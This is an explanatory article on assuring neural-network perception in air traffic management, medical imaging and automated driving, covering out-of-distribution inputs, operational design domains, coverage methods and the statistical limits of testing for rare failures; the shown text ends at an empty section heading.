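# Neural-network perception in air traffic management, medical diagnosis and automated driving: assurance requirements for out-of-distribution inputs

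## What perception networks do and why they strain safety assurance

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as a camera image, lidar sweep or medical scan, into statements like "aircraft on runway", "enlarged heart" or "pedestrian ahead". Airports, hospitals and carmakers use these networks or are trying them out, and in all three settings a wrong statement can contribute to a death. The methods engineers there have used for decades to show that software is safe assume that people first write down what a program should do and then write code that does it. A perception network instead learns its behaviour from examples, and on an input unlike those examples it can be badly wrong without any outward sign.

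At an airport, a perception network can use images from a camera on the control tower to mark aircraft and obstacles on the runway for the controller. In a hospital, one can read chest X-rays and flag those that appear to show disease. In a car, one can detect pedestrians and pass their positions to the software that brakes and steers. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists detecting runway debris among the best-known safety uses at aerodromes, but adds that not every product on the market is as reliable or mature as it should be.

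### From pixels to scores

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. A network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable parameters (the weights), adds up the results and, in the commonest design, sets negative sums to zero. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each category. For a classifier with $K$ categories, a function by the name of softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into numbers that look like probabilities:

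$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the tower network has the categories "aircraft", "vehicle" and "empty runway", and an image yields logits of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "aircraft" 94%.

The weights come from training. People label a large set of images, a cost function measures the gap between the network's scores and the labels, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. The developers hold back some labelled images to test the trained network. In safety-related products, they usually then freeze the model so its weights stay the same in service.

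A training set is in effect a sample from a larger population of images, such as images of one airport in particular seasons, scans from particular hospitals, or images of particular cities' streets. This population is called the training distribution. The cost function measures performance only on images from this distribution, so the network's behaviour on other images is an unplanned by-product of training.

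### Why the answer is often a confident one

Softmax scores add up to 100% across the known categories whatever the image shows, so a network trained to recognise aircraft, vehicles and empty runways would still divide 100% among those three categories when shown a photograph of a sofa. Many X-ray classifiers and object detectors score each category separately and can return low scores for all of them. This only partly solves the problem, because a pedestrian detector gives the same output when the road is empty as when it misses a person who looks unlike anyone in its training set.

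A network can be highly confident on strange inputs for two reasons, the first of which is extrapolation. A network that sets negative sums to zero behaves like a linear function far from its training data, so the gaps between logits tend to keep growing as inputs move further away. If an odd image doubles the three logits above to 8, 2 and 0, the score for "aircraft" rises from 94% to 99.7%, even though the image is no more like an aircraft. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings about this from 2016 onwards, including a 2019 statement by Hein and colleagues that a softmax classifier's output cannot identify inputs far from the training data as out-of-distribution.

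The other source is loss of information. A network discards most of the information in an image before its last layer, so very different images can produce nearly the same numbers there. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues (2021) consider this overlap a bigger cause of the problem than extrapolation. If they are right, a better output formula cannot fix it, because the network has already discarded the information that distinguished the unfamiliar image from the familiar one.

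*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured networks' overconfidence on unfamiliar images. One test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplane, cat and truck. An ordinary network's top score averaged 98% on familiar test images, 84% on photographs of house numbers and 86% on textures. A network that favoured none of the ten categories would give a top score of 10%. The effect is common but varies widely. In the same paper, a network trained on handwritten digits gave one set of texture images an average top score of only 27%, while a network trained on pictures of clothing gave the same set 94%. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs exploit gaps like the one between 98% and the lower averages on unfamiliar photographs, but a single score of 90% could come from a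 familiar or an unfamiliar image.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would never or very rarely produce. An input can be new without being OOD. For example, every image the tower camera takes tomorrow will be new, but most will closely resemble the training images. EASA calls data that developers did not see "out of sample" and data from a different distribution "out of distribution", and warns that data from another time, place or set of conditions are likely to be OOD.

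Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the categories and $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. On the road, the usual causes are lighting and weather, according to *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Semantic novelty, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls "semantic shift", is the appearance of a kind of thing for which the network has no category. Drift is a gradual change in the inputs after deployment, and it can involve either covariate shift or semantic novelty.

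| | Control-tower camera | Chest X-ray software | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | First snow at an airport with only snow-free training images | A scanner from another manufacturer | Low sun on a wet road |
| Semantic novelty | A drone, if the labels cover only aircraft and vehicles | A disease that no label covers | A deer, if the labels cover only people |
| Drift | Grime slowly building up on the lens | Patients who are older each year | Electric scooters spreading through a city |

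Which row a case belongs in depends as much on the labels as on the images. A person on an electric scooter is a covariate shift if the labelling rules count riders as pedestrians, and a novelty if no category covers them. An input can also be OOD while falling within the conditions the system is approved for (its operational design domain, in driving). Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its approved conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but may still be unfamiliar because the training set held too few pictures of it.

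Sensor faults, such as a loose camera mount, can also make perception go wrong. They often produce OOD images, and Hodge and colleagues count blurred cameras and vibrating mounts among the causes of covariate shift. But a technician can repair a mount, whereas in fog every component works as built. Other faults produce familiar images. If a camera keeps sending its last good frame of an empty runway, an OOD detector will not flag the image.

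Perception networks make errors even on familiar inputs. In tests by Tang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 6% of images from its own distribution. Developers can estimate this error rate before release by testing the network on more images from the same distribution. They can't do the same for out-of-distribution inputs, because nobody can draw a representative sample of all the inputs outside that distribution.

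In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the input, searching for a small change that produces a large error. The altered input may therefore differ very little from a familiar one. EASA gives the example of an attacker who projects images onto a runway so that a landing aid reports an object there. Because attackers search for a network's weak points, estimates of how often unusual inputs such as fog occur by chance are of little use in assessing attacks.

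### What assurance asks for

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an unnoticed vehicle on the runway while an aircraft is landing. Assurance is the planned work of producing grounds for confidence that a system controls its hazards. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable rules.

The amount of assurance work depends on the assurance level, which is based on how severe the consequences of a failure could be. DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, has design assurance levels (DALs) from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The car standard ISO 26262 has levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, and the medical-software standard IEC 62304 has safety classes from A to C. In both of these standards, A is the least demanding.

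Developers of autonomous systems commonly gather their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe how this argument applies to a single network. Engineers start from a hazard of the whole system (the car strikes someone crossing the road), work out how the pedestrian detector could contribute to it, and derive requirements for the detector, such as the distance at which it must detect a person. The argument has to hold for as long as the system is in service, so evidence from operation can invalidate it.

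Laws, standards and guidance differ in legal force. A law is binding. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, for example, sets out what civil aviation in the European Union must achieve. A standard is an agreed technical method, usually written by an industry committee, and it gains regulatory weight when an authority accepts it as a way to comply with the law. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept DO-178C in this way (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). Guidance tells applicants what an authority is likely to expect. EASA's concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as not yet definitive. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue for comment.

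### Why the conventional method does not carry over

DO-178C works by tracing code to requirements. Suppose the software must sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. Engineers refine this requirement into detailed ones, a programmer writes the few lines that implement them, and a reviewer can follow the link in both directions. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches suggests that a requirement is missing or that the program contains a function nobody asked for.

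For a perception network, the difficulty starts at the top of this chain. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a conference keynote, uses pedestrian detection as its example of a problem that is hard to specify. An engineer can write the requirement "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" but cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The training images supply that missing definition and so become part of the specification. But if the images alone define what is correct, no one can say that a set without wheelchair users is wrong.

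Tracing behaviour to requirements also fails. The program that runs a network is short, mostly loops that multiply and add, and an engineer can easily trace it to requirements. But the network's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to "recognise a child behind a parked car". Test coverage, which should expose unintended functions, becomes meaningless too. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage.

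The aviation industry has documented this mismatch. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which both write aerospace standards, set up a joint working group in 2019. In April 2021 the group published its gap analysis as both SAE International's AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE's ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). The analysis examined how and why developers cannot rely on the existing standards for airborne and ground systems, including those for air traffic management, when they use machine learning. According to the group's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the main reason is that the old standards assume engineering from knowledge, designs that people can read, and source code that traces to functional requirements, none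 of which a learned model offers. Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the gap analysis, including gaps in training data that lead to unintended behaviour and the difficulty of using probabilistic outputs in systems designed for deterministic ones.

AIR6988 / ER-022 covers only aviation standards, but its reasoning applies to ISO 26262 with little change, since that standard also relies on traceable requirements and structural coverage. IEC 62304 requires less at the code level. It mainly links requirements to tests and risk control measures, so the coverage problem matters less there, though the missing specification is just as much of a problem.

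Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, largely within the existing framework. The function was advisory and at level D, and the network replaced a conventional algorithm that took a lot of computation. Engineers can compare the network's answers with the algorithm's on as many inputs as they like. They can't check a perception network this way, because no algorithm gives the right answer to whether an image contains a person.

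A replacement method is still being developed. In 2021 the working group's roadmap gave 2022 as the publication date for a first machine-learning standard; EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists that standard, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It is based on "learning assurance", an idea EASA shares, in which evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model's performance replaces much of the evidence that tracing provided. OOD inputs remain difficult to handle under this method. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set, so a network can generalise well in this sense and still fail in snow if its training data contained none. EASA treats performance on OOD inputs separately, as robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance "under all foreseeable conditions", leaving the applicant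 to specify those conditions.

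## Specifying the conditions a network is approved for

All three sectors start by specifying in writing the conditions in which a system may be used. The developer must show that the system is safe in those conditions, and nobody may rely on it in any others. Without specified conditions, testing would never end, and a result such as "finds 99% of runways" would mean little, because it depends on which weather, light and airports the test included.

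### Three forms of boundary

In aviation, EASA defines operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions in which the whole system must work, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers the more detailed conditions for the machine-learning component inside it. One of EASA's worked examples is a landing aid from Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the ground ahead, a neural network finds the runway, and conventional software turns the runway's position into guidance for the pilot. The system is for hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. The main OD parameters are altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds image brightness and contrast, which affect the network but which a pilot would rarely think of as operating conditions.

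The ranges in the ODD can be narrower than those in the OD. If the network performs poorly in light rain, the developer can leave rain out of the ODD, and the rest of the system must then handle it. Occasionally a range is wider, because training on more extreme values than the system will encounter can improve performance. EASA also wants the ODD to include the distribution of values within each range. There is less reason to expect a network to work in haze if one in a thousand of its training images showed haze than if one in three did.

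In driving, the ODD comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD covers the driving system or one of its features, such as a motorway pilot that works by day, below a certain speed and without snow. A carmaker's ODD is therefore closer to EASA's OD than to EASA's ODD. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn readers about this difference in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. ISO 34503 provides a common format for describing an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (fixed things such as roads and junctions), environment (weather, light, radio connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself), and a table marks each condition as included or excluded.

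Medicine's counterpart is the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for. For example, the software might be intended to help radiologists find collapsed lungs on frontal chest X-rays of adults taken with digital X-ray machines. The statement limits the patient group, the acquisition device and the image protocol (here, the frontal view), and it also specifies the purpose, which an ODD usually doesn't. If software is approved for moving urgent cases up the queue, a hospital that uses it to rule out disease is outside the intended use, even though the images are the same.

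| | Applies to | Typical limits | Who or what can check them in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation OD | The whole system | Airspace, altitude, weather, time of day | Pilot, controller, other instruments |
| Aviation ODD | The machine-learning component | The OD's limits, refined, plus brightness, contrast or blur | Software that monitors the component's inputs |
| Driving ODD | The driving system or a feature of it | Road type, speed, weather, traffic | Driver or vehicle, depending on the level of automation |
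| Medical intended use | The software as a product | Purpose, patient group, device, image protocol | Hospital staff, or software that reads the image file's header |

### Deriving the domain

EASA tells applicants to define an OD and an ODD but doesn't tell them how. Werner and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a procedure for doing so. The developer first describes who will use the system and in which situations, including some outside its operating conditions, and uses this description to build an OD table in the style of ISO 34503. The developer then breaks the system down into functions, identifies those that a network performs, and goes through the OD row by row to decide which conditions matter to that network. The resulting ODD table has two extra columns, one for each parameter's distribution and one for the sensor that measures it.

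The test case was PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. Its OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and traffic densities of up to 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile, and excludes adverse weather. The specification for the network that gives vertical advice omits latitude and longitude. It also replaces absolute altitude with the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, because the advice depends only on that difference.

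A weak point of the procedure is that it treats any condition missing from the table as having no effect on the system, which the developers have to confirm. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting of conditions is partly subjective and that developers of deep networks often don't know which patterns in the data the network relies on. This is manageable for PYCASX because the network's inputs are a handful of numbers with known physical meanings. But when the input comes from a camera, developers who don't know which visual patterns the network uses can't know which conditions belong in the table.

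### Outside the domain and outside the distribution

An ODD describes operating conditions in human terms, such as "daylight" and "no rain". The training distribution depends on which images the developers collected. The two may not match, so an image from the landing camera can belong to both, only the ODD, only the training distribution, or neither.

| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
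| **Inside the ODD** | A clear midday approach to a runway much like those in the training set | A clear midday approach to a runway beside a large solar farm, when no training image shows one |
| **Outside the ODD** | An approach in light rain, which the training set contains but the ODD excludes | A night approach, when all training images show daylight |

The network's measured error rate applies to an ordinary midday approach. A night approach violates a written time-of-day limit, which can be checked with a clock, and an out-of-distribution detector also has a good chance of flagging the dark image.

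Developers may exclude rain from a network's operational design domain (ODD) because the network made too many errors in it, even though the training data included rainy images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector will probably not flag rain in that case, because the network was trained on it. Only a check of the weather itself would show that the network is operating outside its ODD, so an OOD detector can't replace ODD monitoring.

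The solar farm is the dangerous case because it meets the written conditions but is unlike anything the network was trained to distinguish from a runway. Altitude, distance, weather, brightness and contrast are all within their ranges, so every check of those conditions passes. The pilot is using the system as approved and has no reason to distrust it, even though the camera is sending the network long dark rectangles with bright edges. Testing before approval may also have missed the weakness. If the training and test images came from the same flights, neither set contains a solar farm, and the measured error rate does not cover one.

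EASA's glossary uses the term "novelty" for some of these inputs, those that lie inside the ODD as written but would have been outside it if the description had included at least one more parameter. (The term is unrelated to semantic novelty.) Once engineers have found the solar farm, they can add a parameter for large reflective structures near the runway and exclude them, or collect images and train on them. Other inputs inside the ODD, such as Hodge and colleagues' rare European traffic sign, reveal a gap in the training data rather than a flaw in the ODD. The network's output may be equally wrong in both cases, and somebody has to notice the problem before anyone can fix it. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, has a related category of unknown hazardous scenarios.

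Neither boundary can replace the other, so a system needs a check for each while in service. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, a DLR poster about vision-based landing, Torens and Gupta separate the task of supervising the environmental conditions from that of checking whether the operating conditions match the training distribution. EASA's requirements for the component also list monitoring the ODD and detecting OOD inputs separately.

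### Arguing that the tests cover the domain

Before approval, the developer can reduce the dangerous combination by showing that the data reach every part of the ODD. EASA calls a data set complete if it covers the whole ODD sufficiently, and representative if its distribution resembles the one in operation. A million images of sunny approaches might represent a desert airport well and still be incomplete for an ODD that includes haze. A set with equal numbers of images for every condition would be complete but not representative, because no real airport has every condition equally often.

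One method EASA suggests for checking completeness is to cut each parameter's range into intervals, or bins. Every combination of bins forms a cell, and the developer counts the data points in each. If parameter $i$ has $n_i$ bins, the number of cells is

$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$$

Suppose an engineer divides the landing camera's operating conditions into 10 bins for distance, 6 for time of day and 4 for weather. That gives 240 cells, which a flight-test campaign could fill. Adding altitude (10 bins), sideways deviation (10) and glide slope (5) raises the number to 120,000, and adding brightness and contrast (5 each) raises it to 3 million. At 30 test images per cell, the engineer would need 90 million images, even with only eight parameters and rather coarse bins.

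Covering only pairs of parameters takes fewer images. In the same example, there are only 1,299 combinations of two bins from different parameters, and a single image covers 28 of them. EASA asks for this pairwise coverage when developers evaluate the trained network's performance. But a test set can include every pair of conditions and still omit a hazard that needs three together, such as glare that hides the runway only when the sun is low, the surface is wet and the aircraft is far away. EASA separately asks that the test data cover the whole ODD.

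Engineers can also reduce the number of cells. Some parameters depend on each other. For example, altitude and distance together largely determine the glide slope, so treating the glide slope as a separate dimension multiplies the number of cells by five and adds almost no information. Dropping it leaves about 600,000 cells. The permitted range of one parameter can also depend on another, as when the network may be used from five kilometres away in clear air but only from two in haze. EASA allows for such correlated ranges in both the OD and the ODD. Finally, engineers can remove combinations that can't occur, such as a cloudless sky with heavy rain. Each removal needs a reason, because cells removed by mistake won't be tested.

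EASA does not specify how fine the bins should be or how many data points each cell needs. Citing the European research project MLEAP, it says assessing completeness requires several methods, applied case by case, and usually extensive expert judgement.

### A coverage method for collision avoidance

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) turn these steps into a fixed sequence in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. The engineer groups similar parameters, works out how the remaining ones depend on each other, removes impossible or uncritical combinations, sets the bins, and compares the cells with the recorded tests. Coverage is sufficient only if every remaining cell contains at least one data point. The method lists any empty cells so that engineers can create new tests for them.

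The case study is VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It has five parameters: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values). The bins and values combine into 55,296,000 cells. The study fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells.

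It then removed two groups of cells. The first contains encounters in which the aircraft can't reach the same altitude in time. With $\tau$ seconds left, a closing speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute (about 53 feet per second) and a near collision defined as a gap under 100 feet, the largest difference in altitude that still matters is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}$$

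At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds onwards the full range of 1,500 feet counts. The second group contains encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Removing both groups left 76,416 cells, 60% fewer than before.

The researchers compared these cells with 1.97 million data points from their earlier work. The points fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.6%). Low figures are unsurprising because nobody had designed the earlier tests for coverage, but they still show that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its coverage. In the set of 192,000 cells, each occupied cell held about 300 points on average, while more than 96% of cells were empty.

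Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative, meaning that it discards no safety-relevant combination. That holds only under their assumptions. The largest cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came from assuming that the other aircraft flies level and leaving out the previous advice. Real aircraft climb and descend, and if both can do so, the maximum closing speed doubles. The limit on altitude difference is sound as long as the assumed speeds hold, because no advice could bring the aircraft together in time. Removing diverging encounters is harder to defend. If the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the other and descending, and the network wrongly advises a climb, the network creates the conflict in a cell that the method has removed from the test list.

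Even full coverage would show only that the tests had reached every region, and Stefani and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for safety. The network can give the right answer at one point in a cell and the wrong answer at a neighbouring point.

### Drawing the boundary from data

A group that overlaps with the VerticalCAS team works in the opposite direction. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operating conditions instead of asking experts to write it first. Every recorded point $x_i$ becomes the centre of a smooth bump, or kernel, whose height at another point $x$ measures how close $x$ is:

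$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the bump's width. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps and isolated points get narrow ones, so a single stray recording adds little to the domain. The method then combines all the bumps into one score between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two nearby recordings give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the combined score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The method uses held-out recordings to set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of future conditions, such as 10%. This guarantee assumes that future conditions come from the same source as the held-out recordings, so it may not hold if conditions drift. When engineers know of conditions that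 must stay outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearest bumps until the score there is low enough.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system with known ODDs, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded points respectively. Over 99% of the test conditions that the derived ODDs accepted were inside the known ODDs. However, at the threshold for a 10% exclusion rate, the derived ODDs contained only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODDs.

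They also compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. They declared one region of the vertical system's domain off limits and left it out of the data. The hull extended across the gap and accepted 55% of test points from the region. The kernel method accepted 4%, or 0.6% when they also gave it examples of forbidden points.

For recorded parameters, this approach nearly eliminates the dangerous combination, because the ODD extends only as far as the data. But it leaves no independent description against which people could judge the data. If nobody recorded approaches in haze, a data-derived ODD excludes haze, even if the operator needs the system to work in it. Unsafe conditions that were recorded end up inside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD reflects where data are dense, not what is safe.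 They present the approach as a support for expert-written ODDs and did not test it with mislabelled data or with conditions that shift between development and operation.

### From a few parameters to images

In both collision-avoidance studies, the ODD parameters are essentially the network's own inputs. Each cell of the VerticalCAS grid contains nearly identical inputs, so a test inside a cell is close to every other input in it. The landing camera's network receives 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. If each were split into just "low" and "high", the number of cells would have more than 236,000 digits. Engineers therefore have to describe images by a few parameters, such as distance and weather, and each cell then contains many very different images. The approach with the solar farm and the one without it share a cell, and a single image of either would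 mark that cell as covered. EASA acknowledges that such parameters "might be too shallow" for images and that no one can codify every possible background.

The kernel method has difficulty with images because it relies on distances. Moving a runway a few pixels to the left hardly changes the scene but changes thousands of pixel values, whereas a small vehicle on the runway changes only a few. Sparse data can also make the method inaccurate, even with few dimensions. In a synthetic test with five parameters, the default bump widths and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the derived region overlapped the true one by less than 3%. Narrower bumps raised the overlap to as much as 59%.

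One alternative is to measure coverage or distance in the network's internal features instead of in pixels. But the network may have discarded the detail that distinguishes an unfamiliar image, and Stefani and colleagues note that inputs with different meanings can end up close together in that feature space. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their comparison because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

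In the meantime, developers can take two steps that Daedalean took in its work on the landing camera. The company planned its data split so that the test images would not come only from runways in the training set, which exposes the network to some of the variation that no parameter describes. It also supplemented the parameter check with a discriminator, an algorithm that estimates whether a data set comes from the intended distribution, using a type of OOD score that other systems apply during operation. Under EASA's criterion, a discriminator gives a high probability for in-distribution data sets and a low one for OOD data sets. Developers can check the first part with images they already have, but to check the second they need unfamiliar images, and they can only use the kinds they have thought of.

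## What testing can and cannot show about rare failures

If a network finds the runway in all 3,000 of its test images, its measured error rate is zero, but this only shows that failures are unlikely to be common. The lower the failure rate required for safety, the more tests are needed to demonstrate it, and the number soon becomes impractical. Estimating a failure rate from tests also assumes that inputs in service resemble the test inputs, which is not true of OOD inputs.

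### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the network fails on a randomly drawn input. If the trials are independent, $n$ trials in a row succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so the bound is $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no errors in 3,000 images, the bound is one failure in 1,000. One error would raise it to about $4.7/n$, or one in 630.

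A large number of test inputs can overstate the evidence if the inputs are not independent. At ten frames per second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover five minutes of flight over the same ground in the same light, so they are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

Safety engineers often state safety targets as failures per hour of operation. To show at 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in ten million hours, a developer would need 30 million hours of operation without a failure. One system would take about 3,400 years to run that long, and a hundred systems running in parallel would take about 34 years.

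### Two arguments from 1993

Some civil aviation equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such strict targets are reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long testing to such a standard would take. It assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

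In one experiment, repairing faults reduced a program's failure probability per input from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach its target failure rate after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs per second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults. Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems, but a system that receives one input per minute and has a target of one failure per billion hours would still need 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which for a perception network means correctly labelling every image.

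Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a prior belief. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for at least another $t$ hours is

$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free. Someone who wants even odds on a million failure-free hours after such a test must have been almost as confident before testing began. A development method's good track record adds less confidence than one might hope. If the method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next.

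Littlewood and Strigini also explain that debugging yields diminishing returns because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can rule that out. This is a particular difficulty for neural networks because retraining can change every weight, whereas a repair to conventional code may change only a few lines. Test results from before the retraining therefore no longer apply to the network in service.

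Neither paper sets a fixed limit on what testing can establish. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reject the numerical limits others had attributed to them and acknowledge that cheap computing makes much longer simulated tests possible. But confidence in those tests depends on whether the simulation is faithful and the program that checks the outputs is correct.

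### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar statistics to automated cars. Its benchmarks were the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the much higher rate of reported injuries.

| What test driving should show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
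| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers (80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million miles in the first row also come from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

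The fleet of 100 cars now looks dated. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that crash statistics from a large fleet can show that a car already on sale has been safe, but regulators have to decide whether to allow a new one. Koopman (2025), an automated-vehicle safety specialist, added in the same discussion that each software update and each change in the environment may invalidate the miles already driven.

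### From generalisation gap to safety margin

Statistical learning theory offers another way to reason from development data to operation. The in-sample error $E_{in}$ is the network's error on its training data, and the out-of-sample error $E_{out}$ is its expected error in operation. The generalisation gap is the difference:

$$G = |E_{out} - E_{in}|$$

In objective LM-04 of its concept paper, EASA asks applicants for a bound on this gap. A bound has the form $P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$: for all but a small share $\delta$ of the training sets that the developer might have drawn, the gap is smaller than $\varepsilon$. A classic bound of this kind is

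$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and ten million training images, the formula gives a gap of up to 55 percentage points, which is useless. Getting it down to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

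It therefore also allows bounds that use a separate test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin at 95% confidence of

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

for $n$ independent test images. About 60,000 images give a margin of half a percentage point.

EASA's anticipated means of compliance MOC SA-01-8 includes this margin in the safety assessment. The developer chooses an error measure that reflects the hazard, such as the share of images in which the network misplaces the runway by a dangerous distance. If the safety assessment allows an error rate of 2% and the margin is 0.5 percentage points, the network's error rate in development must be no more than 1.5%. Engineers then convert the error rate, with its margin, into a probability of failure and work out how the conventional software downstream changes that probability.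 If the margin makes the target unattainable, they can constrain the training more tightly or redesign the system around the network.

EASA cautions that these error rates are averages. Suppose a network errs on one image in 1,000, and 1% of images show haze. It could be wrong on one hazy image in ten and right on all the others. A pilot in haze would then face a hundred times the average error rate, often for many frames in a row, so software that smooths out isolated errors might not help. EASA therefore also asks developers to look for regions of the ODD where errors cluster.

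### What a shift does to the error rate

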